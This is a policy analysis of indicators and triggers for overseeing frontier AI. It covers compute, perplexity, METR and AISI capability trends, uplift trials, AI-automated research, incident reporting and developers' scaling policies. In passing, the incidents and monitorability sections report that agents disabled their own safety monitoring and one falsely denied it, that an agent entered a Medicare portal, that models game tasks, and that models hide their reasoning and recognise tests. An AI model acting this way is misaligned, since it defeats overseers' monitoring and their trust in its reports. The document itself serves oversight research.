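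In both cases, companies volunteered the information the government needed. In the cryptography case, the government also had an agency with decades of relevant skill. VandeHei thinks that only the NSA has the people to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis, but Transformer counts CAISI's small staff among the strongest technical experts in Washington. Both judgments can be true if one is about codebreaking and the other about AI, and a good testing system would need both kinds of expertise.

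VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He calls this "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of the government's caution. Such a regime is difficult to reconcile with an order that disclaims any power to license models. Outsiders can dispute the British institute's Mythos results because it published them along with their limits, but they cannot do the same for a model that officials rejected in private, or find out how many of the rejections were false alarms.

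## Which measurements could give early warning about frontier AI

The UK AI Security Institute could tell how far Claude Mythos Preview had advanced because it had tested earlier models in similar ways, but by then the model already existed. A regulator that takes two or three years to build oversight needs earlier warning. It can look for a measurement that changes years before a dangerous ability arrives, but for frontier AI it will mostly have to extrapolate the trend in one that changes later.

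### Four tests for an indicator

A regulator can judge a proposed indicator by four tests:

- *Warning time* is how far ahead of the event the measurement changes. If it is shorter than the build time, the regulator has to extrapolate the rest.
- *False alarms and misses* are the two kinds of error. A false alarm wastes money and may lead officials to ignore the next warning, while a miss leaves them unprepared.
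- *Manipulation* is a change in the reading without a matching change in the danger. A developer can cause it on purpose, or simply by training its models on problems like those in the test.
- *Observation* concerns who can take the measurement and how soon the regulator sees it.

The FDA based its gene therapy forecast on a count of applications. That count would have met most of the criteria for a useful early-warning measurement, but it still led the agency to expect too many approvals. Most measurements of frontier AI are also hard for a regulator to observe.

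### Training compute

According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), the compute thresholds in European and American law are based on the assumption that researchers can roughly forecast how good a model will be from the computation and data that go into it. They could do so for several years, while companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Officials could therefore watch the few companies able to buy enough chips. Caputo warned that the connection between these inputs and a model's ability was weakening as companies turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

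In December 2026 Anthropic provided strong evidence that training computation had become a poor guide to a model's capability. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. The models below that figure included some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

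According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic had not left out a large part of the total. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more. The threshold in the American laws may therefore still cover the largest models, but a company as efficient as Anthropic could build a highly capable model without reaching it.

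*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result falls to a tenth in about 15 months. President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If that rate has held since then, a developer could now get the result that took 10²⁶ operations then with about 4 × 10²³, less than a twentieth of even the European threshold.

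Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the change to affect its own models more than those of most competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that affect them most. But a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress at the estimated rate, and AI that helps with algorithmic research could shorten that, so a legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold.

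McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, although in California the definition of an incident, not the threshold, excluded it.

Compute does not give much warning time either. If a training run takes four months and the developer reports it on the first day, officials get four months' warning. They can see growth in the industry's total computing power earlier, but they cannot tell from it which model will be dangerous. Only the developer knows how much compute a particular model uses, and AI companies usually keep that figure secret from their competitors. International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres may also miss dangerous models. backslashN raises the concern that smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough to train one, if they are not already.

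### Pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the result of pretraining instead of the computation that went into it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity as a common measure, and he published OpenAI's own record to start the process.

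For METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They compared 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. Caputo had reported signs that pretraining progress was slowing, but if these figures are right, it has since recovered.

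In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also stresses that loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer can therefore measure loss before finishing the model, which gives some early warning, but the measurement may not reflect what the model learns later.

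Perplexity has already missed much of the progress in frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The progress between them came almost entirely after pretraining, especially from the shift to reasoning models. A regulator who tracked only perplexity from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

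Nobody knows which abilities a model will have at a given level of loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. A regulator could learn from this to expect new capabilities, but not which experts, such as biologists or cryptographers, to hire.

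Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token looks lower even if its models are no better. Measuring loss per character of the same text would help, but the companies would need a text that none of them had used in training. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test sample was small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change of slope is an artefact of measurement, but doubts this himself.

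Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the accompanying data included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Testing only public models therefore shows where the frontier was some time ago. Outsiders know this because two companies chose to disclose it, and either company could stop doing so.

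### Capability tests

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how quickly AI models are improving. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives each AI model six attempts at every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

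The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works by itself. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, because an experienced employee would already know the project.

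The horizon has grown steadily for years, which makes it easier to extrapolate than most measurements, but its growth rate depends on the period measured. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record since 2019, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. Each is a defensible estimate of how fast AI is improving, and over two years they imply growth by factors of about 13, 48 and 300.

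Estimates of AI progress also depend on the tasks used. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike temperature scales, no scale of AI ability has units of constant size, so statements about how fast AI ability grows partly reflect the choice of scale. The objection is sound, but it matters less to a regulator concerned with one ability, such as breaking into a network, than to someone measuring intelligence in general.

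Models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for METR, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful. Progress on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore give a false alarm about progress on work that requires judgment.

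An outside tester usually learns about a model shortly before the public does. METR recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using the same kind of access that customers have and some information from Anthropic. It published them on November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text (METR, 2026). Evaluating a public model takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models because it lacks the staff. A state body with more people could evaluate those too.

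Developers can also raise scores by training models on similar problems, and models sometimes use a trick to get credit for a task without doing it. METR uses software to search its results for such tricks, then has several people check the suspicious cases.

### Scoring the British cyber forecast

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar method for hacking tasks, and its trend is close to an official forecast of a dangerous ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

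The eight-month estimate implies that the tasks became about 1.5 times as long between November and April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the 4.7-month estimate implies about 2.1 times. The actual increase is unknown because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen other cyber tests and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

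The forecast therefore missed by about seven months within half a year, in the dangerous direction. Calling it a forecast may be unfair, since AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. But AISI also says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and preparing requires projecting the trend forward.

Part of the error was about the past. The February estimate covered the period since late 2024, so the doubling time had probably been shorter than eight months well before AISI published its first figure. AISI also checked whether the revised estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The next two models still broke the trend. This kind of check shows how well a line fits the existing points, but it doesn't guard against a change of slope.

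Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match the model's cyber abilities. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Another forecaster made predictions for all of 2026 on January 14, and a month later judged those on software engineering "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

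A regulator would do better to correct for these errors by planning for a range of doubling times than by replacing one exact number with a faster one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support for assuming that progress is faster than the trend, since three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April. But the errors all come from one period of rapid progress and are not independent of one another, so they don't show that progress will always be faster. Forecasts can also be too optimistic, as they were in 2016 when companies predicted driverless cars years too early.

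After its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed the industrial simulation that the earlier one had failed. A single test before release can therefore be out of date within weeks.

### Trials with people

A trial can show whether people do better with a model's help, which is closer to the harm a regulator fears than what the model can do by itself in a test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

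A trial in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help gives useful evidence against a false alarm, because a model might answer every written question about the procedure and the novices might still fail to carry it out. The result is also hard for a developer to manipulate, because it depends on what people manage to do in the laboratory.

But the trial was already out of date when it appeared in February 2026. If METR's horizon doubles every 131 days, it roughly triples from mid-2025 to February 2026 and grows about fifteenfold from mid-2025 to December 2026. Nobody knows how growth in software ability translates into help for a novice biologist, but assuming that the result still holds would be rash.

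A trial of this size can also miss a real effect. Suppose researchers split 153 people into two nearly equal groups, and AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%. By the usual statistical standard, the trial would detect that difference only about 40% of the time. Doubling the number of novices who can do something dangerous would matter a great deal, so a finding of "no significant difference" provides limited reassurance.

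Trials can be faster if they compare one model with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This small pilot covered a single task and measured the gain from a newer model, not the total gain from AI. But a testing body could repeat it with every major release, and the series of results would show a trend, which one large trial cannot do.

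### AI research done by AI

Many forecasters now watch how much AI speeds up AI research, because it could make every other trend steeper. Measuring this speedup should give earlier warning than ability tests, since faster research comes before the better models it produces. But it is the hardest of the candidate measurements to make, because the research happens inside a few companies.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the first results. From July 13 to 20, AI-driven research took about 12% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research, and safety work took about 6%.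 One week is too short to show a trend, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definitions.

METR did a fuller study in October 2026, examining Anthropic's research from the inside. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and three times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think an AI that could replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason.

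The report is a weak basis for such a large revision, because outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that the redactions mattered. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report also relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

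The acceleration may also have a cause other than AI research assistants. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, compares the companies on an index that Epoch AI builds from many tests. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI research assistants were responsible, the leading company's pace would probably have doubled a second time, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later. METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not, and outsiders can't settle the question while that evidence stays private.

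Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a measure that auditors could check. Each company would log everything its chips do, including who ran each job and which model it involved, and publish the share of its computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, the share is 66% for a company working at full speed and 20% for one that has agreed to slow down. They concede that a company under pressure could game the basic version, for instance by mislabelling work, and estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That error would not hide a fall from 66% to 20%, but it could hide most of a change in a category as small as Anthropic's safety work.

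### Incidents

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a more serious delay. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

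Incident counts lag because, before a regulator sees an incident, something has to go wrong, someone has to notice, and the company has to decide to report it, investigate, and write the report. OpenAI took days just to notice the Hugging Face attack. If a new ability doubles every five months, a three-month delay means that officials read about agents when much more capable ones are already in use.

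Near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test and harms nobody, can give earlier warning, but only if officials learn of them quickly.

Counts of AI agent incidents, like counts of car crashes, mean little without a measure of exposure. For agents, the equivalent of Waymo's mileage would be the hours they worked, broken down by what they had permission to do. No law requires companies to report this data.

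A company can also lower its incident count by not looking for incidents. A regulator who ranked companies by count would penalize OpenAI for publishing cases and favor a competitor that publishes none. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. An agent that interferes with monitoring can also damage the records a company would use to count incidents.

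### Whether the readings can be trusted

Most of these measurements depend on people being able to see what a model is doing. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it to check whether a model is cheating, has recognised that it is being tested, or is deliberately doing badly. If this reasoning becomes less informative, a good test result is weaker evidence, and a low incident count may just mean that incidents went unnoticed.

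In May 2026 AISI published a study of whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. By December it had reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring models. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

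Pachocki expects that as pretraining loss falls, current ways of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will more often recognise tests. A regulator could therefore also use the loss, along with direct tests of how well reviewers can follow a model's reasoning, to decide how much confidence to place in other measurements. When monitoring gets worse, it makes sense to widen the margin of error on a reassuring result, even if the result itself has not changed.

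Monitorability is a poor early warning of any particular danger, because a harmless model's reasoning can also be hard to follow. The measure is also easy to spoil, since a developer that trained its models to produce tidy, acceptable reasoning would make the record look better but less useful.

### Warning time against build time

Suppose an oversight agency takes two years to build, and a government wants it working before AI models can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The 40 hours are arbitrary, and a government would choose its own threshold for each danger. If the length of the tasks models can complete, called their time horizon, doubles every five months, it will double 4.8 times in two years, growing about 28-fold. The government must therefore start building the agency when models can complete tasks that take an expert about 86 minutes.

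| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon at which to start, two-year build | Horizon at which to start, one-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 times | 5 hours | 14 hours |
| 5 months | 28 times | 86 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| 4 months | 64 times | 38 minutes | 5 hours |
| 3 months | 256 times | 9 minutes | 2.5 hours |

On METR's current scale, the frontier passed 86 minutes in the spring of 2025, between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and OpenAI's o3 (121 minutes). An agency begun then would be ready in the spring of 2027. At the time, a model that could complete only half of the coding tasks that take a person about an hour and a half would have looked like a weak reason to found an agency.

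Overestimating the doubling time can delay oversight by months. A government that assumed a doubling time of eight months would start building its agency when the horizon reached five hours. If the true doubling time was five months, the horizon would reach 40 hours after 15 months, and the agency would be nine months late. The delay is the build time multiplied by (1 − true doubling time ÷ assumed doubling time), so halving the build time halves the delay, whatever the size of the forecasting error. A government can shorten the build time by hiring faster, even if forecasters never agree on a doubling time.

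Reporting delays also leave officials less time to act. If they see each result three months after a model reaches that level inside a company, they need 27 months of warning instead of 24. With a five-month doubling time, they would have to start at 57 minutes instead of 86.

Uncertainty about how fast the horizon grows also changes when to start building. Suppose the government thinks doubling times of three, four, five and eight months are equally likely. In the earlier invented example, building early was worthwhile once the chance of success within the build time exceeded 25%. Here that happens when the horizon reaches 38 minutes, because it would then reach 40 hours within two years if the doubling time were three or four months, a 50% chance. The government should therefore start about six months earlier than if it were sure the doubling time was five months. If an early agency would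 also issue rules that slow useful work, which raised the required chance to 55%, the government should wait until the horizon reaches 86 minutes.

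## Fixing in advance what an indicator will set off

A government may know which reading should worry it and still do nothing when that reading arrives. AI's hacking ability exceeded two of the AI Security Institute's trend lines within six months, and no rule required anyone to respond. The Chicago exchange was better prepared in May 2010 because its staff had already decided how large a fall in price would stop trading. A *trigger* is a value of an indicator that is fixed in advance and leads to a stated action. Setting a trigger lets people argue about the response before anyone knows who will lose by it.

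### If-then commitments

Most existing triggers for frontier AI are promises that developers have made about their own models. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model gained certain abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

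The if-then form suits a technology whose timing nobody can predict, because the company can decide what it will do without deciding when. The form spread quickly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and the laws in California, New York and the EU drew on them.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reviewed how the policy had worked. The level 3 safeguards had been in force since May 2025 at a cost the company could bear, and it credited the policy with making staff treat such safeguards as a condition of release. The thresholds worked less well, because models approached them without clearly crossing them. In biology, for example, the models passed most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were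 also ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to be available before such a trial ends. It applied the safeguards as a precaution. But it had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and an uncertain crossing gave it little evidence to persuade them with.

Anthropic also concluded that no company could meet some of the higher standards alone, so version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund point out that the new version also dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. That promise had always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency" and was later widened to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic now publishes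 a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

### Thresholds that move

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless. The history of one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that does AI research, gives these critics some support. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its update log and its prospectus.

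| Date | What happened to the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits this into two levels: automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 10, 2026 | It finds that its best model has not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out is increasingly difficult |
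| February 24, 2026 | It drops the lower level |
| April 2026 | It specifies that the remaining level means doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate |
| November 10, 2026 | It declares that it has met the threshold |

Anthropic removed the lower level two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out. Under the old rules, reaching that level would have required the company to make a full case that it had the risks under control. Anthropic's reasons included the disadvantages of acting alone. Williams and Freund report another reason, which applies to any such scheme. If reaching a threshold sets off very expensive safeguards, a company has a motive not to declare that it has reached it.

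The July change is easier to defend. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would look unchanged and the threshold in version 3.4 would not be met. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend is weak evidence of one. But if the shortage ended, the threshold would be met only after the acceleration had begun.

Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met, which a company intent only on avoiding it would not have done. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors that the judgment rested on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Basing the decision on expected models gives more warning but relies on a forecast that outsiders cannot check.

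Reaching this threshold set off few firm consequences. The policy then commits Anthropic to security research, central records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. One of the associated goals, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards, was already complete, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The strictest promise is to delay development until the company can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it lapses when Anthropic loses that lead. OpenAI is so close behind that this condition probably isn't met.

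On November 30 Anthropic announced stronger steps, none of which the policy had prescribed. It would not use a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training it. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

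Like Anthropic, OpenAI has loosened its terms. In April 2025 it revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A regulator can't stop companies from changing their minds, but it can slow the change. It could let a company tighten a threshold immediately but make it wait six months to loosen one, and the looser threshold would not apply to models already in training. Anthropic keeps past versions of its policy on its website and logs the main changes in each, so outsiders could easily check whether it had complied.

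### Earlier and finer triggers

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed a remedy for vague thresholds a year before Anthropic described the problem. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests attaching triggers to precursors, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Testers would arrange these skills in zones, from basic abilities to the unacceptable one, and each zone would set off its own response.

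Developers would tell a government testing body about a precursor skill as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The body would guard the information more closely the nearer the skill came to being dangerous, and would warn its counterparts abroad. Apollo wants the industry's Frontier Model Forum to start work on the list of skills, and standards organisations to agree on it eventually.

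In the British cyber tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. A trigger that required a full takeover would not have gone off, but one set at 12 steps would have, before Mythos Preview existed. Besides giving earlier warning, a graded scale gives people less reason to deny that a threshold has been crossed, because the first responses can be small.

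Precursors give reliable warning only if models acquire skills in roughly the expected order. A model might reach the dangerous result without passing through a listed step, and the trigger at that step would then not go off. After each new model, testers could check whether any model had reached a later zone without an earlier one and, if so, revise the list.

### When an incident should go up a level

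Some triggers have to respond to events. In April 2026 Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, proposed eight criteria for raising an incident with other governments. Officials would apply them in sequence:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the case fall outside the scheme, as a military matter might?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model, or did the developer lose control of one? Any of these goes up at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
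4. Does the incident share a cause with others, so that officials should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it need several countries?
7. Is there permanent damage with effects across a border?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers may share?

The criteria lead to one of three results, which are to escalate the incident, send an alert or take no international action. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied them to ten cases. Five came out as escalations and two as alerts, and the team discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The same team wrote the criteria and scored the cases, so the exercise exposes gaps better than it measures accuracy.

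Existing law has several gaps. California's definition of an incident generally requires confirmed harm, even when a model is stolen, although the developer who detects the theft may never learn what the thieves do with the model. The third criterion would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not. Public health already has such a rule. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a government must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS.

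Existing AI laws also judge incidents one at a time. European financial firms, by contrast, must add together computer failures with the same cause, and their reporting rules use measurable limits, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Banks track fraud against a normal level and respond when losses exceed it, and Gomez and colleagues propose doing the same for such harms. A rise to 0.1% could be the trigger, since it would affect about 200,000 more people if the number of users stayed the same.

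A trigger works only if someone records the events it depends on. Even a precise trigger can fail. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme, launched in 2017, paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them had died in a second country. It paid for Covid-19 only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

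### Rules that run without a decision

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the simplest kind of automatic rule. The end of training triggers it, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. People can dispute only whether the model advances the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, along with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and slower development overall.

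The law Amodei proposes would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. Over the six further generations of models that Häggström's argument assumes, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a public model, so 14 days allows one round of tests and almost no time to act on the results. Amodei has suggested that the delay could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

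A rule can also tighten continuously. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a program that monitors a deployed AI system and estimates how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and its model. Each component has a risk budget, and when an estimate exceeds it, the program cuts back the use of that component. The paper proves limits on false alarms and detection delays, but only under stated assumptions, and someone must first quantify harm. Circuit breakers on stock exchanges are a cruder version that works because prices are easy to measure. Even so, the market-wide rule was not triggered in the Flash Crash, and the price limits introduced later were triggered far too often in August 2015.

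### A worked design

Suppose AI models become dangerous once they can do tasks in some hazardous field that take an expert 40 hours. A state testing body measures the models' time horizon in that field every quarter. As in the earlier example, doubling times of three, four, five and eight months are equally likely. The costs and harms below are invented.

Each step is worth taking when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the danger arrives within the step's lead time.

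| Step | Yearly cost | Yearly harm prevented | Chance required | Lead time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand reports | $2 million | $40 million | 5% | 2 years | 9 minutes |
| Hire staff and build tests | $50 million | $200 million | 25% | 2 years | 38 minutes |
| Require tests before release | $150 million | $300 million | 50% | 1 year | 7.6 hours |
| Restrict release | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | 80% | 3 months | 31 hours |

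Reporting comes first because it costs so little that a 5% chance justifies it. A restriction needs much stronger evidence because it costs a great deal if the alarm is false. It can also wait longer, provided the legislature has already granted the power, because an order takes effect in weeks while an agency takes years to build. If the restriction prevented $20 billion of harm instead, the required chance would fall to 10% and the trigger to 20 hours, but the restriction would still be the last step.

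The testing body should only take the measurements. Another agency would set the triggers, and its head would have 14 days to carry out the action or publish reasons for refusing. The Federation of American Scientists objected to the American scheme because one official does both jobs. If a new model passes several triggers at once, all the lower steps should follow together. On METR's software tasks, frontier models have passed the first two readings and probably the third, so a government starting now on hacking or software would have no time to introduce the steps gradually.

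The rules should also cover how each measure ends. The reporting duty would lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it with a fresh measurement. A restriction would end after 60 days unless a different kind of test, such as a trial with people, confirmed the danger. The developer could also demand a retest by an outside laboratory. Hiring is harder to reverse, but staff can move to another hazard, as the gene therapy committee did in the 1980s. When export controls took Fable 5 offline for 18 days, customers had no published test or expiry date to wait for.

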